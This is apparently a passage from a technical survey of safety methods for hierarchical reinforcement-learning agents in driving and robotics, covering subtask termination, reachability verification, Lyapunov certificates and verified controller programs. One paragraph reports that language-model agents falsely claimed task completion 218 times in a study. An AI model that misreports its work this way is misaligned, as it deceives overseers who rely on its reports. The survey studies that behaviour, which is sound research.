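- ηK_low ≥ K_th and ηK_high < K_th.

Only the last of these can end a path because of danger ahead, and it applies only if the path the high-level policy originally proposed scored below the risk threshold. If that path was too risky, the system replaces it with the most valuable alternative below the threshold, or with the least risky one if none qualifies. The car then keeps to the replacement for the rest of the second, even if the risk rises. This gap is odd because the need for a replacement suggests that the traffic was already difficult.

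During that time, the car relies on a correction at the lower level. When the score is too high, the system picks the action with the highest estimated value from the range between the learned policy's action and that of a cautious rule-based controller. That range includes the learned action, so the correction may change nothing. However, the reward penalizes risk, which should lower the estimates for riskier actions if the agent has learned those estimates well.

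Jin and colleagues compared their agent with and without three safety measures (path replacement, lower-level correction and early termination). In the simulator Highway-Env, the measures cut the collision rate from 0.07% to 0.03%. On HighD, a dataset of recorded motorway traffic, they cut it from 0.05% to 0.02%. Average speed barely changed. Because the comparison removed all three measures at once, it doesn't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from early termination.

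The collision rates are hard to interpret because the paper never defines them. Jin and colleagues tested over 100 episodes, so a single episode with a collision would give a rate of 1%. Even if they pooled 100 episodes from each of their five training runs, the smallest possible rate above zero would be 0.2%. The reported rates of 0.03% and 0.07% are lower than that, so they cannot be shares of episodes, but they could be shares of time steps. An episode lasts at most 100 seconds, or 1,000 steps, so 0.03% of steps could mean as many as 30 collisions in 100 episodes, and 0.07% as many as 70. If so, the safety measures help a great deal, but the car is still far from safe.

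A plain single-level policy had a collision rate of 0.01% in Highway-Env, lower than that of either version of the hierarchical agent. Jin and colleagues dismissed the policy as overly conservative, and it did drive about 30% more slowly.

### Ending a subtask with some probability

A threshold treats a risk just below it as acceptable and one just above it as unacceptable. Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues (2022), in *SHAIL*, describe a smoother rule. Their agent learns to drive by imitating recordings of human drivers, and its high-level policy chooses among simple subtasks. If p_safe(s, o) is the predicted probability that subtask o is safe from state s, the subtask ends with probability

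β(s) = 1 − p_safe(s, o).

The same prediction affects which subtask starts next. The agent multiplies its learned preference for each subtask by p_safe and rescales the results to add up to 1. The rule extends earlier work by Mirchevska and colleagues, whose motorway agent aimed for a gap in the traffic and returned control to the high-level policy if it could no longer reach the gap.

One drawback of ending subtasks at random is that a subtask with a 20% chance of being safe still has a 20% chance of continuing for another step. A subtask that is 90% safe at every step also has a 65% chance of ending within ten steps, so the same risk produces far more interruptions if the car makes ten decisions a second than if it makes one. The rescaling also ignores how dangerous the situation is overall. If the only two subtasks are 2% and 1% safe, and the agent would otherwise choose them equally often,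 it picks the safer one two-thirds of the time, just as it would if they were 80% and 40% safe.

The experiments in *SHAIL* avoid the first two effects because they use a yes-or-no prediction. A subtask holds a constant acceleration to reach a certain speed at a certain time, and it counts as unsafe if this would lead to a collision with another vehicle that keeps its present velocity. The strongest braking subtask, HardBrake, always counts as safe. Assuming constant velocity is better than assuming that other vehicles stand still, but it still predicts traffic poorly in a roundabout, where vehicles constantly turn, slow down and give way.

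Jamgochian and colleagues tested the agent at a roundabout, using recordings of over 750 vehicles. The agent controlled only its acceleration along a recorded path. On the training recording, it got through without a collision in 77.7% of episodes, compared with 53.0% for a version that had neither the safety prediction nor early termination. On a recording it had not trained on, the figures were 64.4% and 39.9%.

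The safety layer therefore helped in both tests, though results without it varied widely between training runs. As with Jin and colleagues' system, the comparison does not separate the effect of ending subtasks early from the effect of choosing safer ones at the start. Even with a braking subtask always available, the agent collided in more than a fifth of episodes on familiar traffic and more than a third on unfamiliar traffic. Replayed traffic can cause collisions that are not the agent's fault, but the simulator let other vehicles react when such a collision was about to happen. HardBrake was therefore not safe in every state where the agent needed it, although it was labelled as safe.

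### Starting recovery after a violation

*Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher et al., 2024) describes an agent with two subtasks, one for the task and one for recovery. The task subtask ends when the agent violates a constraint. Recovery starts in that state and runs until the agent no longer violates any constraint.

Whether this is early enough depends on the constraint. A car that drifts over a lane marking can steer back, but it cannot undo hitting a pedestrian. In the driving benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, a collision ends the episode, so recovery under this definition never starts.

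The agent that Zhou and colleagues built switches sooner. It extends Recovery RL, an earlier method in which a safety critic predicts future violations and a recovery policy takes over when the prediction exceeds a limit. They changed how the policies learn by reducing the weight of the task reward during training wherever the critic predicts danger, so that the agent concentrates on avoiding violations there.

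Compared with Recovery RL on the driving benchmark, this method cut average collisions from 0.24 to 0.078 and lane departures from 33 to 13. Task reward was also a third lower, at 83 instead of 125, so some of the improvement may come from the car attempting less. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and Recovery RL's results varied a lot between them. Both agents switch to a recovery policy, so the comparison tests the training method and gives no evidence about the best moment to switch.

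A second experiment, with a simulated four-legged robot, shows how a fallback subtask can fail. The robot had to avoid both obstacles and falling over. When Zhou and colleagues gave falling a high weight in Recovery RL, the recovery policy ignored obstacles. With a low weight, the robot tended to collapse in front of them. A fallback has to respect every constraint, including those unrelated to why the agent switched to it.

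### When stopping halfway is more dangerous than carrying on

In the frozen-traffic example, the lane change ended after 3.1 seconds. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the car is 1.8 metres wide, and it moves sideways at a steady 0.7 m/s. At that point, the car is partly in both lanes. It would need another 0.7 seconds to clear its old lane, but 1.9 seconds to move back out of the new one.

The other car is now 48.75 metres behind and still travelling at 40 m/s. If the agent's car stays at 30 m/s, a driver behind who takes 1 second to react can avoid it by braking at only 1.3 m/s². If the agent's car switches to Emergency and brakes at 8 m/s², the same driver would have to brake at more than 12 m/s², which is more than the example allows any vehicle. The limits on the agent's actions might soften its braking, but holding its lateral position would still leave it in both lanes. The safety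 test correctly detected that the margin had become too small, but the obvious response, switching to Emergency, causes the crash.

In De Cooman and Suykens' system, the high-level policy might have other subtasks available, such as Maintain or a lane change back to the right. The system chooses by expected reward among the subtasks that pass the test, but that test still treats the traffic as frozen. The speed condition can also strand the car. If traffic slows to below 3 m/s during a lane change, the lane change ends wherever the car is and cannot restart until the car speeds up again.

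A designer has two sound ways to deal with this. One is to continue the subtask only if a fallback will still be safe after the next step, as Bouraine and colleagues' robot does with braking as its fallback. The subtask must therefore end while the agent can still end it safely, and a test that waits until the present state looks dangerous comes too late.

The other is to commit, which means that past a certain point the subtask always runs to its end. The designer must have checked before that point that it can finish safely whatever the traffic does. Pilots follow a similar rule on take-off. Above a calculated speed, they continue even if an engine fails, because too little runway remains to stop. If a manoeuvre has a stretch where the agent can neither stop nor finish safely, it has the same gap as between Yield and Cross at the pedestrian crossing, and the agent must not start it.

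Frequent terminations can also keep the agent from finishing its subtasks. In some small trials, De Cooman and Suykens let the high-level policy interrupt subtasks at any time, and the car often abandoned its lane changes. They suggest penalising the agent for each interruption. A safety test can cause similar behaviour if the agent uses the same test for starting and for stopping, because a small change in the gap can end a lane change and another can restart it. Requiring a larger margin to start a lane change than to continue it would reduce this.

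### Effects that arrive after a subtask has ended

A subtask's actions can still affect the agent after the subtask ends. With a half-second delay in its steering, the car in the example would drift another 35 centimetres after the lane change ended. A safety test that checks only the car's position at that moment would miss this drift. The state used in the test also has to include the car's sideways speed and any commands that have not yet taken effect.

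The problem is more severe for software agents, whose actions may take effect minutes later or not at all. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that asks an online service to create an invoice and receives no reply before a time limit. The service may have failed, may have created the invoice, or may still be working on it. If the agent ends the subtask, finds no invoice and sends a second request, the first may still go through later, and the customer would then get two invoices.

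Zhu and colleagues therefore set a strict condition for ending a task, which they call terminal safety. The goal and the safety constraints must hold now and after each effect that a service has accepted but not yet carried out, in the order the effects will arrive. Checking only the final result would miss some failures. Suppose a request to delete a record is pending, followed by a request to create it again. The record exists now and will exist at the end, but anything that depends on it may fail while it is missing.

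The agent usually cannot see which effects are pending, so it keeps a list of every situation consistent with what it has observed. It may declare the task complete only if terminal safety holds in all of them, even the unlikely ones. If a request might take effect at an unknown time, the agent cannot declare completion, however long it waits. In the options framework, the exit state includes the pending effects, and the handover condition must hold for every exit state the agent cannot rule out.

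Zhu and colleagues tested this on 37 simulated cases. Four decision rules, all using the same safety check, reached the goal by the deadline in 30 cases but could certify only 28 of them. A check of the goal alone would have passed the other two. In one, the change had gone through but the agent could not confirm it. In the other, the change took effect after the agent's permission had expired, so the agent met the goal through a violation.

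In these tests the agent had a complete list of the ways each service might behave, which real services rarely provide. Even so, language models did badly when they had to judge for themselves whether a task was complete. In a further 58 episodes, two small models made 218 false claims that a task was complete. When a planning program recommended each next step, they made 76 false claims, and the number of certified completions rose from 9 to 30. The safety check rejected the false claims, but a system that used the model's claims as its termination condition would have started the next subtask each time.

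## Computing where a learned subtask can safely start and where it can end

A safety test that runs while the agent acts may detect a danger only after the subtask has begun. The alternative is to work out in advance where the subtask can end from every state in which it may start. Testing can't cover all of these starting states when states are continuous, because there are infinitely many.

### Following a box of states through a subtask

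Reachability analysis deals with this by following a whole set of starting states at once. The reachable set contains every state the system can get to from them. For one subtask and its handover, the calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a box of starting states, such as every position within 10 cm of the lane centre combined with every speed from 9 to 10 m/s.
2. Find bounds on the actions the network can choose anywhere in the box.
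3. Find bounds on the states the vehicle can reach under those actions by the next time step, including the states it passes through on the way.
4. Check that none of these states is unsafe, then repeat from step 2 with the new box until the subtask must have ended.
5. Check that every state in which the subtask can end lies inside the next subtask's initiation set.

Step 2 bounds the output of each neuron in turn. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum. This function is often an increasing one, such as tanh, in which case the lowest and highest sums give the lowest and highest outputs. For example, if a neuron computes tanh(2p − q), and p and q both lie between 0 and 1, the sum lies between −1 and 2 and the output between −0.76 and 0.96. The output bounds then become the input bounds for the next layer.

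The reachable set usually can't be computed exactly, so tools compute a larger set that contains it, called an over-approximation. This is sound because if the larger set avoids the unsafe states and ends inside the next subtask's initiation set, the true set does too. If the check fails, the subtask may be dangerous, or the computed set may be too large.

### An example with intervals

Suppose a car has a subtask called Centre that brings it back to the middle of its lane. Let y be the car's sideways offset in metres. Each second, the policy moves the car by u = −0.5y, which halves the offset. Centre may start at any offset up to 0.8 metres and ends after two seconds. The next subtask, Follow, may start within 0.3 metres of the centre. The offset is at most 0.4 metres after one second and 0.2 metres after two, which is within Follow's limit, so the handover is safe.

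Now suppose a tool tracks only the range of y and the range of u. At first, y lies between −0.8 and 0.8 and u between −0.4 and 0.4, so the tool computes a range of −1.2 to 1.2 for y + u. This range includes the case where a car 0.8 metres off centre steers another 0.4 metres outwards, which this policy never does. The second step starts from the inflated range and gives ±1.8 metres. The true range halves every second while the computed one grows by half, because each step starts with the error from the previous step and adds more.

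Splitting the starting range into pieces reduces the error. From offsets between 0.7 and 0.8, the policy moves the car by between −0.40 and −0.35, so the new range is 0.30 to 0.45. After the second step, the range is 0.075 to 0.30, which just fits inside Follow's initiation set. The ranges computed from the other pieces fit at least as well.

| Number of equal pieces | Largest computed offset after two seconds |
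|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 m |
| 2 | 1.0 m |
| 4 | 0.6 m |
| 8 | 0.4 m |
| 16 | 0.3 m |
| True value | 0.2 m |

The proof needs 16 runs instead of one. If the state had four variables and each needed 16 pieces, it would take 65,536 runs.

Splitting the starting range also can't remove uncertainty that enters later. If gusts push the car sideways by up to 0.1 metres each second, the true offset after two seconds is at most 0.35 metres, but the tool computes a bound of 0.45 metres even when the starting range is a single point at 0.8 metres.

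A better tool tracks how u depends on y. Substituting u = −0.5y gives a new offset of exactly 0.5y, so a single box is enough. With a real network the formula is only approximate, so tools such as Flow* use Taylor models, which describe the state by a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. That interval still tends to grow, but usually much more slowly.

### Verisig and the racing car

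Flow* analyses systems described by differential equations, which suits a vehicle but not a neural network. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) shows how to describe the network with differential equations too. The sigmoid, a common neuron function, is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If a variable z starts at 1/2 and changes at the rate x·z(1 − z) for one unit of artificial time, it ends at exactly σ(x). *Verisig* turns each layer of the network into a phase that follows such equations and joins the phases to the vehicle's equations.

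Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on an underpowered car that has to climb a hill and on a drone that has to avoid obstacles. Verisig's running time grew in proportion to the number of the network's layers. A method based on integer programming was faster on small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) describe a later, harder test in *Case Study*. They trained networks to steer a small racing car round a right-angled bend between two hallways at up to about 2.4 m/s. The car's only sensor was a LiDAR, which measures the distance to the nearest wall along a fan of laser beams. The car could start anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway and had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for the next seven seconds.

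Verisig proved this for seven of the 12 controllers that used 21 beams. The 20 cm range had to be cut into slices of 0.5 or 0.2 cm, and the average slice took between one and 2.4 hours. Even the quickest proof took about 42 hours of processor time for a seven-second drive. With 41 beams, the one controller that Verisig could mostly handle took 3.3 hours per slice, and two of its 100 slices were unfinished after a day. No proof finished with 61 beams, far fewer than the 1,081 in the car's full scan.

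The network accounted for only about a tenth of the running time. Much of the rest came from the beams, because near a corner a beam may hit either of two walls and the analysis has to follow both possibilities.

Ivanov and colleagues then ran all 12 controllers on the real car, ten times each. With most reflective surfaces in the hallway covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe, but only 76 were safe with the surfaces uncovered. A beam that bounces off a shiny surface makes the wall look like open space, and the model used in the proofs did not include such faults. One controller that had passed verification hit a wall in all ten runs with the surfaces uncovered.

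The paper's results give little support for using verification to choose between controllers. In the covered hallway, the seven verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and the other five in 90%, although the paper describes verification as strongly correlated with safe performance there. In the uncovered hallway, the figures were 67% and 58%, but the results varied so much between controllers that this difference may be due to chance.

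### Proving one track segment at a time

A proof that takes days for one bend will not stretch to a whole track, since the error keeps growing. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, divided the track into five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Each has an entry region and an exit region. They proved two things:

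- From anywhere in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a time limit and without touching a wall.
- Every state in the exit region lies in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

These correspond to the safe running and handover conditions, and the entry regions together form W. The time limit also guarantees that the car keeps completing segments. Since the next segment could be of any kind, all five kinds have the same entry region, and the proof covers every track that can be built from them.

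The second check takes little computation. It converts the corners of the exit box into the next segment's coordinates and tests whether they lie in the entry box. If they all do, the whole exit box does too. The handover also stops errors from building up along the track, because the analysis of each segment starts from the same entry box.

Ivanov and colleagues found suitable boxes by starting with small ones and simulating the car. Whenever a run that began inside an entry box ended outside the exit box, they enlarged the exit box to include the end state. They enlarged the entry boxes in the same way. The search fails if a box would have to include a state from which the car crashed. Unlike the pruning that finds the safe starting set, this search doesn't look for the largest set that works, because a small one is enough here and takes less work to verify. Simulation only provides candidate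 boxes, which Verisig must then verify.

The resulting entry region is narrow. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, the car must enter within a band 8 cm wide, heading within a quarter of a degree of straight ahead, at exactly 2.4 m/s. The proof does not cover a car that starts from rest. Training rewarded the car for returning to the middle of the corridor after most turns, which keeps the exit states close together.

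Another set of networks predicts from the LiDAR readings which segment the car is in and selects the controller. The LiDAR has a range of five metres and may not reach the corner at first, so the networks can misclassify a sharp turn as a straight. The proof includes these networks, so it also covers their errors.

For each turn, Ivanov and colleagues enlarged the entry box slightly and cut it into 1,000 pieces. The average time per piece ranged from 5.8 hours for the 90-degree right turn to 12.2 hours for the 120-degree right turn, and some pieces took more than 60 hours. The four turns together took about 36,500 hours of processor time, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if every core was always busy.

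Most of this computing time arises because the controller acts only every 0.1 seconds, so the car may be up to 24 cm into a segment before it responds. Without that uncertainty, each turn needed 20 pieces instead of 1,000, and the total fell to about 208 hours. Processing LiDAR readings also adds time. When the controller received the car's true position instead, the 90-degree right turn took less than two hours in total, although that controller also used a smaller network.

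Straights can be any length above a minimum, so no fixed time limit covers them all. The proof instead identifies a set of offsets, headings and speeds that the car keeps returning to as it moves forward. It shows that the car reaches this set soon after entering a straight and that each return is safe.

Dividing the task also helped with learning. Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks of three sizes to drive a whole example track, and none completed a lap. All of these results come from the simulated car, whose LiDAR has no reflections, so the gap between simulation and the real car found in 2019 remains.

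*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) studies the same kind of car and also uses segments, but examines perception separately. The car moves on a grid and has to finish each segment in fewer than 30 steps. With perfect perception, it always leaves a segment with the heading that the next one requires, so it can safely drive any sequence of segments. Another component tells the car which segment it is in, and this information is assumed to be correct.

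### A proof with no time limit

Another way to keep errors from accumulating is to prove that a set with no unsafe states is invariant, which requires looking only one step ahead. Such a set is hard to find and to check against a neural network.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) splits the check in two. The first part proves that the network's actions have some property, and the second proves that any action with this property keeps the vehicle in the set. For Centre, the first part might prove that u is always within 0.1 of −0.5y. The second would then show that a car within 0.8 metres of the centre moves to within 0.5 metres of it. The property has to link the action to the state, because one that only bounded u between −0.4 and 0.4 would again allow offsets of 1.2 metres.

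*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses a similar division for motorway driving. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. In the paper's model, a car shares a single lane with one other car, either ahead or behind. The other car may accelerate or brake freely within known limits. The controlled car's braking strength and reaction time may also vary within limits.

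Suppose the other car is ahead. Let b be the braking that the controlled car can always rely on, B the hardest the other car can brake, and L the length of a car. The cars must be at least L apart, and their positions x and speeds v must satisfy

x_car + v_car²/(2b) + L < x_lead + v_lead²/(2B).

If both cars brake as hard as these assumptions allow, they stop without touching. This resembles De Cooman and Suykens' braking criterion, but each car has its own braking strength. If the car does anything other than brake fully, it also needs room for the distance it may travel and the speed it may gain before its next decision. The extra term has the same form as the one Mitsch and colleagues proved for robots.

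Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, b is 6 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The following car needs a gap of 18.75 metres if it brakes now, or 33.75 metres if it holds its speed for another half-second before braking.

The theorem prover shows that any controller that obeys these limits avoids collisions forever, whatever the values of the parameters. A separate tool, NCubeV, checks whether a particular network obeys the limits by searching every state in the invariant set for one where the network picks a forbidden action. If there is none, the guarantee applies to the network. Otherwise, NCubeV lists the regions where the network fails.

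The first network could brake, hold its speed or accelerate. In 3.6 hours, NCubeV found 14,917 regions where the network's choice broke the limits. Simulations from points in those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead braked hard. Prebet and colleagues attribute the problem to the training simulator, where the cars ahead seldom brake sharply. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 separate runs that started from safe states with a hard-braking car ahead. It never crashed when a monitor or shield enforced the proved limits.

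They then trained a smaller network in traffic with more emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car ahead. NCubeV still found 11,059 regions where the network failed, and simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with hard braking. These figures are not crash rates, because the search deliberately picked dangerous starting points, but they show that 1,000 test runs without a crash can miss many failures.

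A few of the crashes happened even when the car made an emergency stop, an outcome the proof rules out. They occurred because the simulator moved the cars in coarse time steps, and they disappeared when the steps were finer. The simulator's default controls also differed from the written specification. "Brake" lowered the target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues had to train new networks with different controls before the proof could apply.

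A hierarchical agent can use the invariant set as the initiation set of a "follow" subtask. A lane change would have to end inside that set, but the proof covers only one lane, so the designer would need to verify the lane change separately. The proof also leaves out the case of one car close ahead and another close behind, where the two sets of limits may conflict.

### Regions of attraction from learned Lyapunov functions

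Safe starting sets can also be found using a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at a goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step as the policy moves the agent towards the goal. The agent can't leave the region where V is below some constant, because leaving would require V to rise. For Centre, V = y² works, since each step cuts V to a quarter of its value. A region from which the policy always reaches the goal is called a region of attraction. If this region contains no obstacles, the subtask can safely start anywhere in it.

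*HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) trains a neural network to act as V, using recorded steps of the robot instead of a model of how it moves. A planner lays out a chain of subgoals, each surrounded by a region of attraction that overlaps the next region and contains no obstacle on the map. The robot heads for the next subgoal while it is in the current region or the next one. If it leaves both, a shield sends it back towards the previous subgoal.

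The overlapping regions resemble those of the chained controllers on Burridge and colleagues' juggling robot, but the guarantee here is weaker. A region of attraction keeps the robot inside only while the robot heads for the subgoal at the region's centre. Here the robot is usually heading for the next subgoal, so it can leave the current region at a place where the next region does not overlap it. The shield responds only after the robot has left, and in the published algorithm it pulls the robot back for only one step. If the robot is still outside both regions at the following step, it heads for the next subgoal again.

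The learned V is also only approximately a Lyapunov function. Xiong and colleagues trained five versions on a million recorded steps and tested them on 200,000 others. On average, 0.07% of the tests violated one of the required properties, and the worst version had violations in 0.3%. A proof would require zero violations at every state, including those the robot never visited while recording. In slides on the same work, they report significantly fewer safety violations with the shield over 1,000 simulations, in tasks that included merging and changing lanes.

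Related papers differ in how they learn or check V. *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues) learns V together with the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Graphs* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) connects many learned controllers until their regions of attraction cover the area of interest. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mandal, 2024) uses a sequence of certificates that neural network verifiers check formally. The certificates prove that a simulated spacecraft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe behaviour.

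### Reach-avoid values for many goals

A Lyapunov function shows that the policy reaches the goal, but the designer has to check separately that the region of attraction contains no obstacles. A reach-avoid value function makes this separate check unnecessary, because it measures whether the policy eventually reaches the goal without failing first.

Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, learn such a function for a robot that accepts different goals. For a goal g, let l(s) be zero or negative when the robot has reached it, and let h(s) be positive when the robot has failed, for example by hitting a wall. If s⁺ is the state after one step of the policy, the value is

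V(s; g) = max{ h(s), min{ l(s), V(s⁺; g) } }.

The minimum selects the best moment to count as the arrival, and the maximum keeps the worst safety margin before then. Suppose a run has three states in which l is 2, 1 and −0.5, and h is −1, −0.2 and −0.8. Working backwards from the goal, the values are −0.5, −0.2 and −0.2. The robot succeeds, and the value at the start is set by its closest approach to failure, in the middle state. If h in that state were 0.3, the value at the start would be 0.3, and reaching the goal afterwards would not bring it below zero.

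The subtask's safe starting set for goal g is every state where V(s; g) ≤ 0. The learned function takes the goal as an input, so one network can compute these sets for all goals. If a person asks for a goal with a positive value, the robot looks for a similar goal with a value of zero or below and suggests that instead.

Jeong and colleagues compared the predictions with what the robots did in simulation, where a vehicle had to drive through a narrow passage and an arm had to pick up a mug or bowl.

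| Predicted and actual result | Vehicle | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Success predicted, robot succeeded | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| Failure predicted, robot failed | 39.5% | 14.6% |
| Success predicted, robot failed | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| Failure predicted, robot succeeded | 3.7% | 12.8% |

The third row matters most for safety. For the arm, about one in six predicted successes was a failure, and the network missed nearly half of the actual failures. The arm was tested on states chosen to be close to the boundary between success and failure, so the error rate elsewhere is probably lower. The vehicle was tested on a grid covering the whole state space, and about one in 44 predicted successes failed.

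An ordinary reinforcement learning value function was much worse at warning of failures. In a separate test with the vehicle, it missed a failure in 36% of all runs, compared with 4% for the reach-avoid version. The ordinary function adds up rewards over time, so good steps can make up for a bad one.

The value covers the run only until the robot reaches the goal, so the robot may arrive in a state from which the next subtask can't start. One remedy is to make the next subtask's safe starting set the target, so that l(s) is zero or negative only when the robot is inside that set. The designer would then work backwards from the last subtask, and any error in one learned set would carry over to the set before it.

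### Checking a chain for one particular task

If the designer knows the task in advance, the subtasks need to be safe only in the order the agent will use them. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) takes a task written in temporal logic, such as "visit area 2, but only after area 1", and turns it into a graph of smaller steps. Each step requires the agent to reach one region while avoiding others. The method then searches the graph for a sequence of trained controllers that completes the task from every permitted starting state. The paper demonstrates this on navigation tasks for aerial vehicles.

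One method checks a step by computing over-approximated reachable sets until one fits inside the target region. That set becomes the starting set for the next controller, so the handover needs no separate entry box. But errors carry over from one controller to the next, and a controller reached by two different routes needs two checks because it starts from a different set each time.

Wang and colleagues' conditions require the whole set to enter the target region at the same time step. The check fails if fast runs arrive while slow ones are still outside, even if every run would arrive safely. Their logic also leaves out "always", so the guarantee ends with the task. A drone that has visited its last area still needs a subtask that keeps it safe or lands it.

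### What the methods assume

| Method | Motion | Perception | Other road users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track segments | Known equations, constant throttle | 21 LiDAR beams without faults | None | Proof for any order of five segments |
| Single-lane proof | Known limits on speed, braking and reaction time | Exact positions and speeds | One car, free to act within known limits | Proof of which actions are safe; both networks broke the limits |
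| Temporal-logic chains | Known linear equations | Exact state | None | Proof for one finite task |
| Lyapunov regions | Unknown, learned from recorded steps | Robot's position and a map | No model of their behaviour | Test on recorded steps |
| Reach-avoid values | Deterministic simulator | Exact state, including objects | None | Learned prediction |

Only the single-lane proof allows for another vehicle whose actions are unrestricted. Pearce, Yang and Pinisetty (2021), in *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, point out that a verified racing car of the kind described above will not react appropriately if a bystander walks onto the track, because its network learned to avoid walls. A car following it may also hit it from behind.

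To cover the bystander, a designer would have to add the person's position and possible movements to the starting box and split those ranges too. In the track-segment proof, adding one uncertain distance multiplied the processor time for the turns by about 175.

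## Checking the program that chooses between learned driving manoeuvres

Proving that a neural network drives safely around a single bend can take days of computing. Some designers instead leave the learned manoeuvres unverified and check the part of the agent that chooses between them. They write this part, the high-level policy, by hand as an ordinary program or an automaton (a set of modes with rules for moving from one to another). People can read it, and software can check what it does for every possible input. The check relies on assumptions about the manoeuvres, for example that "turn right" ends in the correct lane if it starts from the stop line.

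Such systems usually state their rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not":

- □p means that p is true at every step from now on.
- ◇p means that p is true now or at some later step.
- ○p means that p is true at the next step.
- p U q means that q becomes true at some point, and p stays true until then.

For example, □(in junction → junction clear) means that the car is never in the junction unless the junction is clear of other traffic. A model checker tests such a rule against every run that a model of the system allows, while runtime verification tests only the current run. A monitor reads each new state and reports when the run breaks the rule. It can detect violations of a "never" rule but not of an "eventually" rule, because the required event may still happen.

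### The master program in HPRL

Gangopadhyay, Soora and Dasgupta (2021), in *Hierarchical Program-Triggered Reinforcement Learning Agents For Automated Driving*, built a system called HPRL. In CARLA, a simulator of city driving, they trained one network for each of five manoeuvres: driving straight, turning left, turning right, changing to the left lane and changing to the right lane. Each network has its own reward and a restricted set of controls. The right-turn network, for instance, cannot steer left.

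A hand-written master program decides when each manoeuvre starts and ends, so it supplies every initiation set and termination condition. It repeats the following loop:

1. Read the positions of other vehicles, the traffic light and the route.
2. Test the safety rules one by one.
3. If the car is breaking a rule, use the safe control for that rule, such as full braking.
4. Otherwise, ask the network for the current part of the route to set the throttle and steering.
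5. Apply the controls, wait briefly and start again.

The five safety rules require the car to:

- stop when the light turns red and stay still until it changes;
- stay still while the vehicle ahead is too close, until that vehicle moves off or a lane change begins;
- make no sideways movement towards a neighbouring vehicle that is too close;
- wait at a junction for vehicles with priority;
- stay still when starting a lane change until the target lane is clear.

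Gangopadhyay and colleagues found no mature tool for checking LTL rules directly on Python code, so they translated the rules by hand into assertions, which are statements that must be true whenever the program reaches a certain line. They then proved the assertions with a tool called Nagini. The rule about the vehicle ahead became several assertions. One requires the hazard test to return "true" whenever the distance is at or below a threshold. Another requires full braking, with no throttle or steering, if there is a hazard and no lane change is under way. A third requires the network to be given control if there is neither a hazard nor a lane change.

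Nagini proved all the assertions in 51 seconds, whereas the track-segment proof, which included the networks, took weeks.

A check like this can find mistakes in the program, such as rules in the wrong order. The loop acts on the first broken rule and skips the rest. Suppose a programmer puts the rule about neighbouring vehicles first, and its safe control straightens the steering without braking. With one vehicle alongside and another stopped ahead, the car would drive into the stopped one. Nagini would reject this program because a hazard ahead would no longer always lead to full braking.

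### Crashes that the HPRL proof allows

The LTL rule about the vehicle ahead requires the car not to move forward. A moving car cannot obey that at the next step, so the assertion instead requires full braking, which still lets the car travel its stopping distance.

Suppose the threshold is fixed at 15 metres, which is just enough for the car in the crossing example to stop from 10 m/s. If the car approaches a stationary lorry at 20 m/s, it brakes fully from 15 metres away, as the program requires, but still hits the lorry at almost 19 m/s, even though every assertion remains true throughout.

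A fixed distance works if it defines the unsafe set and a tool calculates how early the car has to act. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a simulated motorway, with a required gap of 20 metres. Computing the shield took between 0.1 and 50 seconds, and the paper then turns the shield into small decision trees that people can read.

HPRL's lane-change rule has a similar weakness. Gangopadhyay and colleagues count the next lane as clear if it has room for the car plus 2 metres in front and behind. They take the speed of other traffic into account only when the car has to use the oncoming lane. Suppose the car has waited behind a stopped lorry for long enough that the program starts a lane change. A car in the next lane, 5 metres back and travelling at 14 m/s, does not block it. The simpler version of the lane-change network cannot correct the mistake, because its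 inputs describe only the car's own heading, speed and distance to its target. (The version with continuous controls also receives radar data.)

Gangopadhyay and colleagues say that their verification depends on "simple guarantees" from the learned manoeuvres, but they do not list these guarantees or test them separately. Training penalizes collisions and rewards reaching the target, which encourages good behaviour but does not guarantee it. None of the five rules requires the car to stay on the road, so if a learned right turn ends on the pavement, the program may start "drive straight" from there. To rule this out, a designer would need to know every state in which the turn can end, which reachability analysis calculates.

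The driving tests do not show how often such failures happen, because Gangopadhyay and colleagues describe the expected behaviour and provide videos but give no success or collision rates. They ran HPRL in ten scenarios based on the US road-safety regulator's list of common situations before crashes, such as the vehicle ahead braking suddenly or a crossing car running a red light. They also tested it on longer routes among 120 other vehicles. In the scenario where the car loses control, none of the safety rules applies, so the learned "drive straight" policy has to recover without help.

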